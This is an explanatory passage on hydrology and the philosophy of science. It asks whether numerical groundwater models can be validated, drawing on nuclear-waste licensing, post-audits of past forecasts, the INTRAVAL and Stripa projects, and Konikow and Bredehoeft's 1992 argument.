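# Whether numerical models of open natural systems can be validated

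## What a groundwater model is, and why regulators asked for validated ones

Scientists and engineers use numerical models to forecast how natural systems will behave. A numerical model is a set of equations that a computer solves, with inputs chosen to represent a particular system, such as the water under a valley. Most natural systems are open, meaning that nobody knows all of their inputs, boundaries and governing processes or can hold them fixed. Since the early 1990s, hydrologists, philosophers of science and government agencies have disagreed over whether anyone can validate a model of an open system and what "validate" means. The disagreement grew out of groundwater modelling, because in the 1980s governments were planning to bury nuclear waste and needed to know where water might carry it over thousands of years.

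### How water moves underground

Below a certain depth, water fills the pores and cracks in soil and rock. A layer that yields a useful supply to wells is called an aquifer. Groundwater flows from higher to lower hydraulic head. The head at a point is the height, measured from a fixed level such as sea level, to which water would rise in a narrow pipe open at that point. Head combines the water's elevation with its pressure, so groundwater can flow upwards if the pressure below is great enough.

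The French engineer Henry Darcy worked out the rule in the 1850s by running water through columns of sand. The flow doubles if the difference in head between the two ends doubles, and it halves if the column is twice as long. The flow also depends on the material, through a constant called hydraulic conductivity, which can be a million times larger for gravel than for clay. Conductivity multiplied by the thickness of the aquifer gives its transmissivity, which measures how easily water moves sideways through the whole layer. An aquifer 50 metres thick with a conductivity of 10 metres a day has a transmissivity of 500 square metres a day. If the head falls by one metre in every kilometre, each metre of the aquifer's width carries half a cubic metre of water a day.

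Darcy's law gives the flow once the heads are known. To find the heads, a modeller also needs conservation of mass: water that enters a block of aquifer must either leave it or stay there in storage. Some enters from neighbouring blocks, and some from above as recharge, the part of the rain and snowmelt that soaks down past the plant roots and reaches the aquifer. Pumping takes water out. Putting Darcy's law into this budget gives one equation, here for an aquifer seen from above as a flat sheet:

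S ∂h/∂t = ∂/∂x (T ∂h/∂x) + ∂/∂y (T ∂h/∂y) + R − W

Here h is the head, t is time, and x and y are directions on the map. T is the transmissivity, and R and W are the recharge and pumping per unit of area. S is the storage coefficient, the volume of water that each unit of area releases when the head drops by one unit. The left side is the rate at which storage changes. The two terms in brackets together give the net flow from the sides according to Darcy's law. A model of contamination also needs an equation for the dissolved substance, which travels with the water, spreads out, sticks to rock and, if it is radioactive, decays.

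### Building a model of one place

Work on a real site starts with a conceptual model, a picture of which layers, boundaries and processes matter there. *A Broad View of Model Validation* (Tsang, 1989), a paper on the safety of waste repositories, divides that picture into structure and processes. Structure is specific to the site and means the layering of the rock, its faults, and the density and length of its fractures. Researchers can often study processes, such as buoyant flow or the dissolving of minerals, in a laboratory.

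A simple example shows the remaining steps. Suppose an aquifer runs 5 kilometres from a ridge to a river. In the conceptual model, the modeller assumes a single uniform layer, recharge spread evenly over it, no flow across the line of the ridge, and a river that fixes the head at the other end. If nothing changes with time, the equation above can be solved exactly, and the head under the ridge is RL²/2T higher than the river, where L is the length of the aquifer. With recharge R of 0.2 millimetres a day and transmissivity T of 500 square metres a day, the difference is 5 metres.

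Then someone measures a well on the ridge and finds a head of 8 metres. The modeller lowers the transmissivity to about 310 so that the calculation matches the measurement. Adjusting inputs until the output fits past measurements is called calibration, or history matching. Raising the recharge to 0.32 millimetres a day would have fitted the measurement just as closely, a problem that critics later emphasized. The modeller can then use the calibrated inputs to forecast that if a drier climate permanently halved the recharge, the head under the ridge would settle at 4 metres.

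Real aquifers are not uniform, so no formula covers them. A computer code instead divides the ground into many cells and solves for the head in each, using inputs that the modeller supplies for every cell. Tsang describes some steps that the ridge example leaves out. Before building anything, the modeller should check for combinations of inputs that no real rock has. Earlier studies of Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository site in Nevada, had paired values for the flow properties of its rock that cannot occur together. The modeller also has to decide which quantity to predict. In badly fractured rock, it is probably impossible to forecast the concentration of a tracer at one point at one moment, but an average over a region and a period may be predictable and may be all that a safety assessment needs. If the code can only handle two dimensions, the modeller has to simplify the site to two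 dimensions and should estimate the error this introduces.

In the National Academies' *Issues in the Development and Use of Models*, a committee on groundwater models concluded that most modelling studies rely on a very limited amount of unreliable data. Properties measured in one place may reveal little about conditions a few metres away, and a typical survey misses fractures that are only centimetres thick but can steer water and contaminants. Drilling is expensive and disturbs the ground being measured. The committee also worried about how judges, juries and heads of agencies would see model results, since computer models tend "to appear more certain, more precise, and more authoritative than they really are".

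### Three things people call a model

In ordinary use, "model" can mean a general code, that code set up with one site's data, or a forecast made with it. The distinction matters because the evidence for each is different.

A code is a program that solves a given set of equations for whatever inputs the user supplies. MODFLOW, which the U.S. Geological Survey released in the 1980s and hydrologists still use worldwide, is a code, although its developers called it a model. Engineers can check a code by mathematics alone, without measuring any real aquifer. For example, they might run the ridge-and-river problem through it and see whether it returns 5 metres. They call this check verification. Tsang thought people should not talk about validating a code, because a code's equations and inputs are taken as given, and validation means questioning them.

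A site model combines the code with a conceptual model and the inputs for one place. It can be tested by comparing the heads it calculates with those measured in wells. In Tsang's view, no model can be validated "in the generic sense". One can call a model validated for a given process or site, but should then state the range of conditions that the observations covered.

A forecast depends on both the site model and what the modeller assumes about the future. In the ridge example, the forecast of 4 metres would be wrong if the climate stayed wet or farmers drilled new wells, even if the modeller had the aquifer exactly right.

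Agencies did not always distinguish between computer codes and models. In the second edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radioactive Waste Management Glossary* (1988), the entry for "computer code" only refers readers to "computer model". So when an official called a model valid, listeners could not easily tell whether this meant that the arithmetic was right, that the description of the site was right, or that the forecast would come true.

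### Why nuclear waste forced the question

In much groundwater work, using words like "validated" loosely does limited harm. A water company that forecasts falling well levels can monitor the wells and revise its model. But spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and a government that plans to bury it has to decide beforehand whether the site is good enough.

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up a procedure for choosing a site. By February 1983 the Department of Energy had identified nine potentially acceptable sites in six states, including Yucca Mountain, according to its environmental assessment *EA-0073* (1986). The Department would apply for a licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would grant or refuse it, and the Environmental Protection Agency would set limits on radioactive releases.

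The Commission published its technical rules, known as 10 CFR Part 60, in the Federal Register (1983), the government's journal of regulations. The rules required waste packages to contain the waste almost completely for a period normally between 300 and 1,000 years. They also limited the rate of release after that and how quickly groundwater could travel from the site before any waste went in. No instrument can directly measure a travel time of many centuries, so it has to be calculated with a groundwater model.

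The rules also limited the evidence the Department could collect. It had to characterise a mountain in great detail but could drill only as many exploratory boreholes as it needed, because each hole might become a path for leaking waste.

Commenters on the draft had asked the Commission to set a definite level of proof, and some wanted a statistical one. The Commission declined. It distinguished the performance standard, which it could express as a number, from the quality of the evidence that a repository would meet that standard. Statistics can deal with measurement errors, but the Commission argued that they cannot quantify how likely it is that the models describe the physical system correctly. Conclusions about long-term performance would have to rest largely on inference, because no test could reproduce the full range of conditions over the whole period. Even a very high calculated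 probability of success would not be enough on its own, since the Commission would still have to judge the models used to calculate it.

The Commission instead asked for "reasonable assurance", a phrase it already used in licensing reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) still included the Commission's admission that proof of performance over such periods is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeated the phrase in its later rule for Yucca Mountain. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an applicant to support its models with an appropriate combination of field tests, tests in the rock at depth, laboratory tests that resemble field conditions, monitoring data and studies of natural analogues. A natural analogue is a place where something similar has already happened over a very long time, such as an ore body from which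 groundwater has been carrying uranium for many thousands of years.

The regulations require models that the applicant has "supported" and do not use the word "validated". The Department of Energy recognised that they set no specific requirement for validation, but its managers ordered a validation method because the models would matter so much in licensing. A group of modellers, experimenters and quality-assurance staff drafted the department's *A Validation Methodology for Performance-Assessment Models* (1989). They expected opponents to challenge the licence in court and wanted a documented answer ready. They also conceded the central difficulty. Validation had traditionally meant comparing a model's predictions with experiments over times and distances like those of its eventual use, which was not possible for a period of up to 10,000 years.

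### What "validated" meant in the 1980s

The most widely quoted definition of validation came from the IAEA's *Radioactive Waste Management Glossary* (1982). Under it, a conceptual model and its code are validated once someone has confirmed that they "provide a good representation of the actual processes occurring in the real system". The IAEA said this should be confirmed by comparing calculations with field observations and experimental measurements.

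In 1986 the Department of Energy defined validation more briefly and boldly, as ascertaining that a code or model "reflects the behavior of the real world". The same words appear in a footnote to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999), a white paper by American and Swedish regulators. The white paper also gives the Commission staff's definition from 1983 and 1984, which described validation as assurance that a model is "a correct representation of the process or system for which it is intended".

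The IAEA's wording is about processes. A person who took it at face value would believe that the modellers had the right physics and chemistry, though "good" leaves open how closely, and would know at least that somebody had checked against measurements. The forecast could still be wrong, because a model with the right processes can have the wrong recharge. The Department's 1986 wording is about behaviour, which is what a worried resident of Nevada would care about. It has no qualifier like "good" and specifies neither a purpose nor a span of time. Anyone who heard that the Department had validated its model of Yucca Mountain in this sense could fairly conclude that the mountain would do what the model predicted.

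Tsang quotes a more cautious definition from 1979, by Schlesinger and colleagues, which requires only that a model be accurate enough for its intended application, within its domain of applicability. The Department's 1989 group moved in that direction. It judged the IAEA's definition adequate for many cases but not strictly appropriate for predictions that nobody can compare with field measurements. It proposed to call a model valid if it was adequate for the problem, logically developed and supported by good data, and if its limitations were well understood. A committee of outside reviewers would decide whether a model qualified, and would reconsider as new data came in. The group did not settle how closely a model had to match an experiment, but it recommended starting work on such criteria soon, to find out whether any model could meet them.

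All of these definitions rely on agreement with measurements, but calibrating a model guarantees some of that agreement. In the ridge example, the calculated head equals the measured one because the modeller chose the transmissivity that made it so. The regulators' white paper observed that with enough adjustable parameters a modeller can get any desired degree of agreement, and that this is calibration, not validation. It added that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the movements of the stars fairly accurately even though it put the Earth at the centre. A model that reproduces the known heads is surely better than one that cannot, but the dispute was over what anyone may claim for a model that fits past data, whether to a licensing board or to the people living near the site.

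## The 1980s: how tests of groundwater predictions came out

Whether a model that fits past data can also forecast is partly an empirical question, and by the early 1990s hydrologists had tested it in two ways. Some had compared forecasts ten or twenty years old with what had happened since, an exercise called a post-audit. Others had joined international projects, led by agencies responsible for nuclear waste, in which teams of modellers tried to reproduce, and occasionally predict, the results of experiments in soil and rock.

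### A forecast for central Arizona

Leonard Konikow, a hydrologist at the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), carried out one of the early post-audits. In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (1986), Konikow tested a 1968 model of the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River basins in central Arizona. Its builder had calibrated it on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast how far water levels would fall from 1965 to 1974. Konikow compared the forecasts with the measured changes in 77 wells and found a poor correlation. The forecast declines were too large by 73 feet (22 metres) on average, with a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres).

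The average error measures the bias shared by the forecasts, and the standard deviation measures the scatter from well to well. Even if someone had known the average error in advance and subtracted 73 feet from every forecast, the forecast for a single well would still typically have missed by about 47 feet. The bias accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the mean squared error, and the scatter accounts for the rest.

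Konikow could explain the bias by the amount of pumping assumed for the next ten years. The assumed total was so far out that it could account for the whole average error. The scatter was harder to explain, because the worst forecasts did not fall where the pumping figures were furthest out, as they should have if those figures were the cause. Konikow suspected the model itself, which treated a three-dimensional system as two-dimensional and left out land subsidence, in which clay layers compact and release water as their water pressure drops. If those were the causes, calibrating the model to 40 years of data had not revealed them.

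### Why forecasts went wrong

A modeller could fairly answer that nobody can foresee pumping, so a wrong guess about it should not count against the model. Forecasts for Avra Valley, next to Tucson, seem to support this. Hanson (1996), in *Postaudit of Head and Transmissivity Estimates and Ground-Water Flow Models*, examined old forecasts made with an electric analog, a network of resistors and capacitors in which voltage represents head and current represents flow. By 1985 the forecast changes in head differed from the actual declines by as much as 50 to 100 feet. The forecasters had the total pumping about right but had put it in the wrong parts of the valley.

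The defence works only if the model would have done well with the right pumping figures, which an auditor can check. In 1965 hydrologists used another electric analog to forecast 1982 water levels in the Blue River basin, a heavily irrigated part of southeastern Nebraska. According to the USGS's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time*, the forecast and measured declines were similar in size, though the measured pattern was more complicated. But the forecasters had greatly underestimated how much water farmers would pump for irrigation. With the true withdrawals, the model would have forecast much larger declines than the wells showed, so the low pumping estimate had hidden an error in the model.

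In *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, Alley and Emery (1986) concluded that the model's storage coefficients were probably too low. A lower coefficient produces a larger drop in head for the same loss of stored water. If pumping removes a layer of water one metre deep from storage, the head drops 5 metres with a coefficient of 0.2 and 10 metres with a coefficient of 0.1. The model also took almost all of the pumped water from storage in one aquifer, although other sources, including the basin's streams, had probably supplied more of it than the modellers allowed. Alley and Emery thought the basic understanding of the basin's hydrology was so uncertain that it greatly limited the reliability of any groundwater model built there.

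The conceptual model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota was more wrong, and no adjustment to the pumping figures could have corrected it. Modellers had predicted that 98 to 99 per cent of the water pumped from the aquifer would leak in from the one above. According to *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, leakage supplied 33 per cent, and between 35 and 53 per cent flowed in sideways through the Sundre aquifer itself.

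Other forecasts failed because the modellers had too short a record. Person and Konikow (1986), in *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*, revisited a model of salt in the groundwater along 18 kilometres of the Arkansas River valley in Colorado. Its builders had calibrated it on one year of data, from 1971–72. It forecast water levels up to 1982 well, but not salinity. Person and Konikow added a missing process, the movement of salt through the ground above the water table, and re-examined the formula that earlier workers had used to estimate salinity from electrical conductance. Even then, when they repeated the 1971–72 data to represent the following decade, the average salinity for 1982 came out about 10 per cent too low. When they used the measured salinity of the surface water instead, the result was within 3 per cent. Surface-water salinity varied so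 much that the modellers would have needed at least four years of samples to calibrate for it.

Stewart and Langevin (1999), in *Post audit of a numerical prediction of wellfield drawdown*, examine a 1981 model that simulated 75 days of pumping without recharge. Its users treated the result as a forecast of the wellfield's long-term effects. The forecast greatly underestimated those effects, because water levels there keep falling slowly for years after pumping starts. Stewart and Langevin still thought the model reasonable for short-term effects close to the wells.

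The USGS says post-audits commonly find that the matching period was too short. It explains that a process or boundary that hardly matters when pumping is light can become important when pumping is heavy. In the Blue River basin in 1965, water levels had fallen significantly only in the north, so the modellers had little chance to learn how the rest of the basin would respond. Hanson saw something similar in Avra Valley, where changes to recharge, inflow and transmissivity made the model fit the conditions of 1940 significantly better but did not improve it for the pumped aquifer of 1940–85.

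In 1992 the hydrogeologists Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five post-audits, none of which had found an accurate forecast. The sample was small and not random, and hydrologists may be more likely to go back to a forecast that already looks wrong. Still, there was very little published evidence that calibration was enough to make a forecast trustworthy.

### Later forecasts that held up

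Some more recent forecasts have done better. After the summit of Kīlauea, in Hawaiʻi, collapsed in 2018, a lake began to form in the deepened crater, and scientists worried that it raised the chance of an explosive eruption. *Modeling groundwater inflow to the new crater lake at Kīlauea Volcano, Hawaiʻi* (Ingebritsen, Flinders and colleagues, 2021) forecast the lake's growth using the permeability of the rock (how easily fluid passes through it) as measured in a nearby research drillhole, without adjusting the measured values to improve the fit. *Post audit of simulated groundwater flow to a short-lived (2019-2020) crater lake* (Flinders, Kauahikaua and colleagues, 2021) compared the forecasts with observations up to December 2020, when lava poured in and boiled the lake away. The models had correctly predicted when the lake would fill and how fast, even though they ignored evaporation and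 recharge.

In Denmark, engineers used a groundwater model to help design a motorway at Silkeborg, where the builders had to pump water to lower a shallow water table. The post-audit, *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023), found the predicted pumping volumes close to the real ones. The auditors then revised the geology using the slopes exposed by the digging, and recalibrated a further version on the pumping data from construction. Compared with those of the later versions, the original model's uncertainty estimates were too low. In two of the three calibrations reported, the 95 per cent confidence limits for the conductivity of the glacial clay differ by more than twenty powers of ten, so the measurements hardly constrained that input. The forecast was still good, presumably because the pumping volume depended mostly on other layers.

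*A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system* (Andersen and Lu, 2003) found more mixed results in an older case, a set of model-designed wells at a military ammunition facility. About a year after start-up, the wells were containing the groundwater over the required area. But water levels had changed less than the model predicted, and the estimates of the ground's hydraulic properties were probably wrong by a factor of two to five.

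These forecasts were easier than those for Arizona and Nebraska, which required guessing a decade of irrigation. At Silkeborg the builders ran the pumps themselves, and at Kīlauea natural events tested the forecast within about two years. The Danish and Hawaiian forecasts each concerned an overall quantity, which is easier to get right than the water level in each of 77 wells, and the ammunition facility could achieve containment even if its forecast had sizeable errors. A forecast for a waste repository has few of these advantages. Good audits are also still rare, and the Danish auditors said they did theirs because such studies were lacking.

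### The international projects

Regulators could not wait for a post-audit of a repository. In 1980 the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate began organising joint studies in which many teams would model the same problems, and three projects followed. The first, INTRACOIN (1981–86), mostly compared computer codes for the movement of radioactive substances, to verify them. HYDROCOIN (1984–90) did the same for groundwater flow and made a limited start on comparing models with experiments. By then the participants had learned how hard that comparison was, and set up INTRAVAL (1987–93) to concentrate on it.

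Twenty-two organisations from 12 countries took part in the first of INTRAVAL's two phases and 23 from 13 countries in the second, including regulators and the bodies that would build the repositories. They worked through 18 test cases, ranging from laboratory experiments a few centimetres across to field sites and natural analogues. For each case in the second phase, a small group close to the experiment compiled the data and set a problem for modellers to simulate. Teams from different organisations then built their own models, at their own expense, and met at workshops to compare results.

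The teams soon found that they disagreed about what would count as success. According to the white paper that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published with its Swedish counterpart, the criteria varied greatly from case to case. For an experiment on uranium passing through a small core of crystalline rock, some modellers thought it was enough to check whether the calibrated inputs were physically reasonable. Others wanted to calibrate on half the data and predict the other half, which still leaves open how closely the predictions must match the data.

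A case about radioactive substances moving through cores of clay produced a sharper test. Experimenters measure how much of the substance comes out of the far end of the core over time, which gives a breakthrough curve, and the modeller calculates the same curve. The difference between the two curves at each moment is a residual. If the model has the right structure and the only error is measurement noise, the residuals should scatter above and below zero with no pattern. If the model lacks a process and, for example, lets the substance through too early, the residuals will stay on one side of zero for a stretch and then on the other, which statisticians call serial correlation. Under the strategy in *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment* (Davis, Olague and Goodrich, 1991), a model has the wrong structure if its residuals show strong serial correlation,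 even if they are small, and an acceptable structure if they show little or none.

Davis and colleagues, who took part in INTRAVAL for Sandia National Laboratories and its contractor, would call a model only "invalid" or "not invalid". They compared "not invalid" to a jury's "not guilty", which does not mean that the defendant is innocent. Confidence in a model could grow as it escaped rejection under a wider range of conditions. The weakness of this approach became clear when Luis and McLaughlin devised statistical tests for a field experiment in New Mexico. Their method could not give the probability of accepting a false model, which for a licensing authority is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. The authority could make the tests stricter, but it would then reject more good models.

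### When several models fit

The teams kept finding that quite different models fitted the same data. At Finnsjön in Sweden, experimenters sent tracers, substances added to water to track its path, through a fracture zone. Several models of how the water carried the tracers matched the measurements, so the teams could not use the data to choose between them. In many cases simple models did nearly as well as complicated ones, partly because there were too few measurements to supply the inputs the complicated ones needed.

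Two models that fit the same test can give different predictions outside the conditions of that test. In the earlier ridge-and-river example, the modeller could match the well either by lowering the transmissivity or by raising the recharge. If a drier climate then reduced the recharge by 0.1 millimetres a day, the first model would forecast a head of 4 metres and the second 5.5. The same effect appeared in INTRAVAL when teams applied their calibrated models to longer distances in a hypothetical problem based on the Finnsjön data. Four of the five models gave fairly similar answers, but the fifth, which allowed for mixing zones and for tracer seeping out of the fractures into the pores of the surrounding rock, gave a different one.

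Calibration could also hide an error in the measured inputs. At Apache Leap in Arizona, researchers let water soak into a dry fracture in a block of volcanic rock and compared the result with a calculation based on properties measured in the laboratory. The calculated curve had about the right shape, but the calculation overestimated the volume of water by a factor of twenty and the distance the water advanced by a factor of eight. Calibrating the fracture's properties to the experiment would have produced a good match, but with values far below the measured ones.

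For the longest timescales, the project relied on a natural analogue, the uranium deposit at Koongarra in northern Australia. Using reasonable assumptions about past climate, two teams calculated that the uranium had been spreading for between half a million and a few million years, which agreed with independent evidence from the landscape. This agreement is encouraging, but a range so wide is not a severe test. Larsson, Pers and colleagues (1997) wrote in their summary of the second phase, *The International INTRAVAL Project*, that the result was not enough to validate repository models in a strict sense.

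### The trench at Las Cruces

In almost every case of the second phase, the modellers already knew the measured results and could adjust their models to fit them. The exception was a site on a cattle ranch near Las Cruces, New Mexico. Researchers there had dug a trench 26.5 metres long and 6 metres deep to study the dry soil in its walls, and covered it to keep the rain off. In the first phase, according to the site report *INTRAVAL Phase 2*, the teams had compared their predictions with contour maps of the wet soil but had made no detailed numerical comparisons. The experimenters therefore ran a new experiment, watering a strip 12 metres by 1.2 metres at 1.82 centimetres a day for 70 days. For about two weeks of that time they added tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that travels with the water.

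The modellers received the soil measurements, data from the earlier experiments, the starting wetness and the watering schedule. Three teams sent in blind predictions from eight models, before they saw the results. The organisers did not count six further models as blind, because the modellers had, or could have had, access to the results. All five teams were American.

No model was clearly the best. The most detailed one divided the soil into 3,621 zones and had the smallest squared errors in water content, but it was not consistently the best on measures of the wet patch's position and spread. The models' predictions of spread were closer to one another than to the experiment, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. A dry layer ran across the measured area, and no model predicted it well. One of the models that did not count as blind started with soil much wetter than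 the real soil. As with the Blue River forecast, an error led to one good result, because the wetter soil made the simulated water move down faster and so gave good estimates of when it would arrive. The model did poorly on many other measures.

The tritium measurements fell within the range of the various predictions, but the water measurements did not. A regulator could not reliably get round such errors by choosing a pessimistic model, because a model that was cautious about how soon the water would arrive was not necessarily cautious about the tritium. Larsson and colleagues concluded that models based on detailed measurements could predict the overall features of the flow. They also thought that uncertainty about the soil might matter more than differences in how the models represented it, even at such a thoroughly studied site. A repository site could not be studied as thoroughly, because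 the drillers would have to leave most of the rock intact.

### Why the participants stopped short of "validated"

By the end of INTRAVAL, the participants generally agreed with Tsang that nobody can validate a model in a generic sense. The committee that summarized the project's findings wrote that there was no such thing as a "validated model", and that validity tends to be specific to an application at a certain site. The test cases explain much of this conclusion. A model that worked in one rock had to be rebuilt for another, the same data were consistent with rival models, and a test at one scale did not show what would happen at a larger one. At Finnsjön, some modellers concluded that calibrating a model over the distances of the experiment could not validate it for the much longer distances that matter in a safety assessment.

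Some participants, like Tsang, still accepted the word "validation" for a given process or site, and Larsson and colleagues described validation as a process that can be more or less complete. But Davis and colleagues wrote that no one could ever validate the models used to assess a repository, because of the times and distances involved. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (Konikow and Bredehoeft, 1992) extended this claim to groundwater models in general.

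Outsiders did not necessarily hear these reservations. The State of Nevada, which sent observers to INTRAVAL, expected the Department of Energy to use the results as validation of its model of water flow at Yucca Mountain. The state said this was acceptable as long as the model was realistic, and that endorsement by such a prestigious group would be highly favourable in licensing.

### Stripa's expert panel

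The Stripa Project (1980–92) worked in a disused mine in the granite of central Sweden. Researchers characterised the rock and designed two validation experiments, and modelling teams predicted the results without knowing them. The participating countries could not agree on what validation was, so the project adopted its own working definition. It would consider a model validated for a given application once an assembled group of recognised experts from the member countries had found its representation of the process or system acceptable.

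The experts asked whether the predictions were of the right order of magnitude and whether the predicted patterns were reasonable compared with the observed ones. They also asked whether the modelling approach was useful for similar rock elsewhere, and whether anyone could collect the data it needed in reasonable time. The same group set and applied these criteria, but a technical subgroup reviewed its process and findings and reported to the project's governing committee. The panel then published its judgements and the reasons for them.

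This procedure had advantages over an unexplained claim that a model was valid. The predictions were blind, the questions were written down, and a reader could see who had decided and why. But it also relied heavily on the panel's judgment. A prediction of "the right order of magnitude" can be several times too high or too low, and another panel could have set a different standard. The four questions covered how well the models had done in the mine and whether the approach would suit similar rock, but not how accurate a forecast would be over thousands of years.

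## 1992: two hydrologists argue that groundwater models cannot be validated

In 1992 the USGS hydrologists Leonard Konikow, who had audited the Arizona forecast, and John Bredehoeft published *Ground-water models cannot be validated* in *Advances in Water Resources*. The journal devoted two issues that year to papers on validating such models. Konikow and Bredehoeft thought hydrologists should stop trying to validate them and stop using the words "validation" and "verification."

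### The argument

Konikow and Bredehoeft took validation to mean a guarantee that the model represents the physical world correctly. This definition is demanding, but the American agencies had defined validation about as strictly in the 1980s. With validation defined this way, Konikow and Bredehoeft only had to show that no test can provide such a guarantee.

Their first reason was that a groundwater model is a scientific hypothesis. A model of a valley contains many claims, such as that a clay layer has no gaps or that a certain share of the rain reaches the aquifer. The philosopher of science Karl Popper had argued that scientists can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. For example, Darcy's law could hold in every sandstone tested so far and still fail in the next, but a single clear exception would show that it does not hold in all sandstones. Konikow and Bredehoeft therefore argued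 that people can test and invalidate a model but cannot validate it.

Popper's argument does not apply quite directly to a groundwater model, because a model of one valley is not a universal law. But a forecast covers the whole aquifer and all future years, while hydrologists can sample only a few points for a short time, so in practice the modeller is in much the same position as someone trying to prove a law.

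Konikow and Bredehoeft's second reason concerned calibration, which adjusts only a model's inputs. They traced model errors to three causes: a faulty conceptual model, numerical errors in the solution, and poor estimates of the inputs. If the conceptual model is wrong, a modeller may still get a good fit by choosing inputs that offset the mistake. Several combinations of inputs may fit equally well, so they called the result of calibration nonunique.

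### Two models with identical heads

The ridge-and-river model could fit the data from its single well in two ways, and the same can happen with perfect data from any number of wells. Suppose an aquifer is 10 kilometres long, with no water crossing one end and a lake holding the head at the other end at a fixed level h0. Recharge R enters evenly along the whole length, and nothing changes with time.

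Let x be the distance from the closed end. All the recharge that enters between the closed end and x has to flow past x, so the flow there is Rx for each metre of the aquifer's width. By Darcy's law, this flow equals the transmissivity T multiplied by the slope of the head. Adding up the slope between x and the lake, at distance L, gives

h(x) = h0 + R(L² − x²)/(2T)

The head depends only on the ratio of recharge (R) to transmissivity (T), so doubling both leaves it unchanged. With a recharge of 0.0001 metres a day and a transmissivity of 100 square metres a day, the head is 50 metres above the lake at the closed end and 37.5 metres above it halfway along. A recharge of 0.0002 and a transmissivity of 200 give the same head at every point, so no one could tell the two models apart by measuring head, even without error in a thousand wells.

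Now suppose a town starts pumping at the closed end and takes q = 0.5 cubic metres a day for each metre of the aquifer's width. Once water levels have settled, the flow towards the lake is smaller by q all the way along, and the head at the closed end has dropped by qL/T, which is 50 metres in the first model and 25 in the second. A pump set 40 metres below the original water level would run dry if the first model were right but keep working if the second were.

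The models also predict different water speeds, and this difference matters more for buried waste. Twice as much water flows through the same rock in the second model. If the aquifer is 50 metres thick and a fifth of its volume is connected pore space, water takes about 190 years to travel the last five kilometres to the lake in the first model and about 95 years in the second.

Extra wells would not help the modeller choose, but measuring the inflow to the lake would, because the first model has 1 cubic metre a day entering along each metre of shore and the second has 2. A longer record of water levels might not be enough. If the storage coefficient doubles along with R and T, the heads in both models also rise and fall identically through time, unless someone pumps or adds a known quantity of water. That disturbance would have to be strong enough to show up in the wells.

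### The three cases

Konikow and Bredehoeft used three real cases to make the same point. The best documented is the upper Coachella Valley, a desert basin in southern California. In 1978 Swain, a USGS modeller, adjusted recharge and transmissivity until the model matched the water levels of 1936, and then adjusted the storage coefficients until it matched those of 1936–68. Swain also compared the model with measurements from 1968–74, which had not been used in the calibration. Many defenders of validation would recommend this procedure.

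From 1973, local agencies let Colorado River water soak into the ground from ponds at the upper end of the valley. They greatly increased the amount in the mid-1980s, adding about 650,000 acre-feet (0.8 cubic kilometres) between 1985 and 1987. The water table under the ponds rose 300 to 400 feet (roughly 90 to 120 metres). Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, ran Swain's model for 1979–86 with the actual recharge and pumping. At most of the wells they show, the calculated water levels were reasonably close to the measured ones up to 1984, but in 1985 and 1986 the calculated rise was much larger than the measured one.

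They considered three explanations. The first was that the transmissivity was too low, but when they raised it to allow for the thicker layer of wet ground, the calculated rise was still much too large. The second was that less water had gone in than the records showed, but the shortfall would have had to be 60,000 to 100,000 acre-feet a year, and a gauge had measured the water on its way to the ponds. The third was that the storage coefficient was too low. When they raised it near the ponds from 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15, the fit for 1985–86 became much better and the fit for 1979–84 slightly worse.

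The physical reason is that the way the ground stored water had changed. Until 1984 the water under the ponds responded as if it were partly confined under pressure, so a little extra water raised the head a lot. In 1985 it began to rise through dry sediment and had to fill the pores as it went. Of the two values of the storage coefficient, the one that fitted the earlier data better failed in the later period.

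Swain had used the model to evaluate a recharge programme, among other things, though a defender could fairly say that nobody should have relied on it for recharge on an untested scale. The model also simulated water quality badly. The river water carried more than 500 milligrams of dissolved solids per litre, against about 200 in the native groundwater, and the solids spread much faster than in the model. Reichard and Meadows suspected that the river water was travelling mostly through the upper part of the aquifer, whereas the two-dimensional model mixed it through the whole depth.

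For the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, the problem concerns the conceptual model. The aquifer is a sandstone under thick layers of shale, and early wells into it flowed at the surface without pumps. Hydrologists argued for decades about where the water came from. In the older account, rain entered the sandstone where it is exposed in the Black Hills and flowed east. In later modelling, in which Bredehoeft took part, a good deal of the water came through the shale. This required the shale as a whole to be much more permeable than small samples of it, presumably because of fractures.

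The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste from weapons production, was dug into the bedded salt in New Mexico. Salt had looked attractive partly because it seemed dry, but small amounts of brine seeped into the excavations. The brine might have been flowing slowly through the salt from far away, or draining from salt near the tunnels that had been disturbed by the digging. Both explanations could account for a few years of seepage, but brine from far away could keep arriving for a very long time, while drainage from the disturbed salt should tail off. Resolving such questions took years of further testing, and *Hydraulic Testing of Salado Formation Evaporates* (Roberts, Beauheim and Domski, 1999) describes new numerical methods for interpreting the tests.

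### What to say instead

Konikow and Bredehoeft considered models valuable tools for analysing groundwater systems, and they thought that testing models and studying the errors led to better ones. They objected to the word "validation" because they thought it would mislead people. In their closing paragraph, which the USGS quoted to its staff in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), they wrote that modellers' usual tests of a model's predictive ability are really calibration, or history matching, and demonstrate its reliability only to a limited degree.

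They proposed seven terms for what modellers do: "history matching", "model calibration", "model testing", "model evaluation", "parameter estimation", "sensitivity testing" and "benchmarking". Sensitivity testing means changing an input to see how much the answer changes, and benchmarking usually means running a code on a standard problem with a known or agreed answer. They hoped these terms would turn attention to understanding the ground and away from "building false confidence into model predictions".

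At least for a regulator, the list is missing a term. All seven terms name activities, but a licensing board has to decide whether a model is good enough to rely on, so it also needs a word for a model that has passed.

### The reply from France

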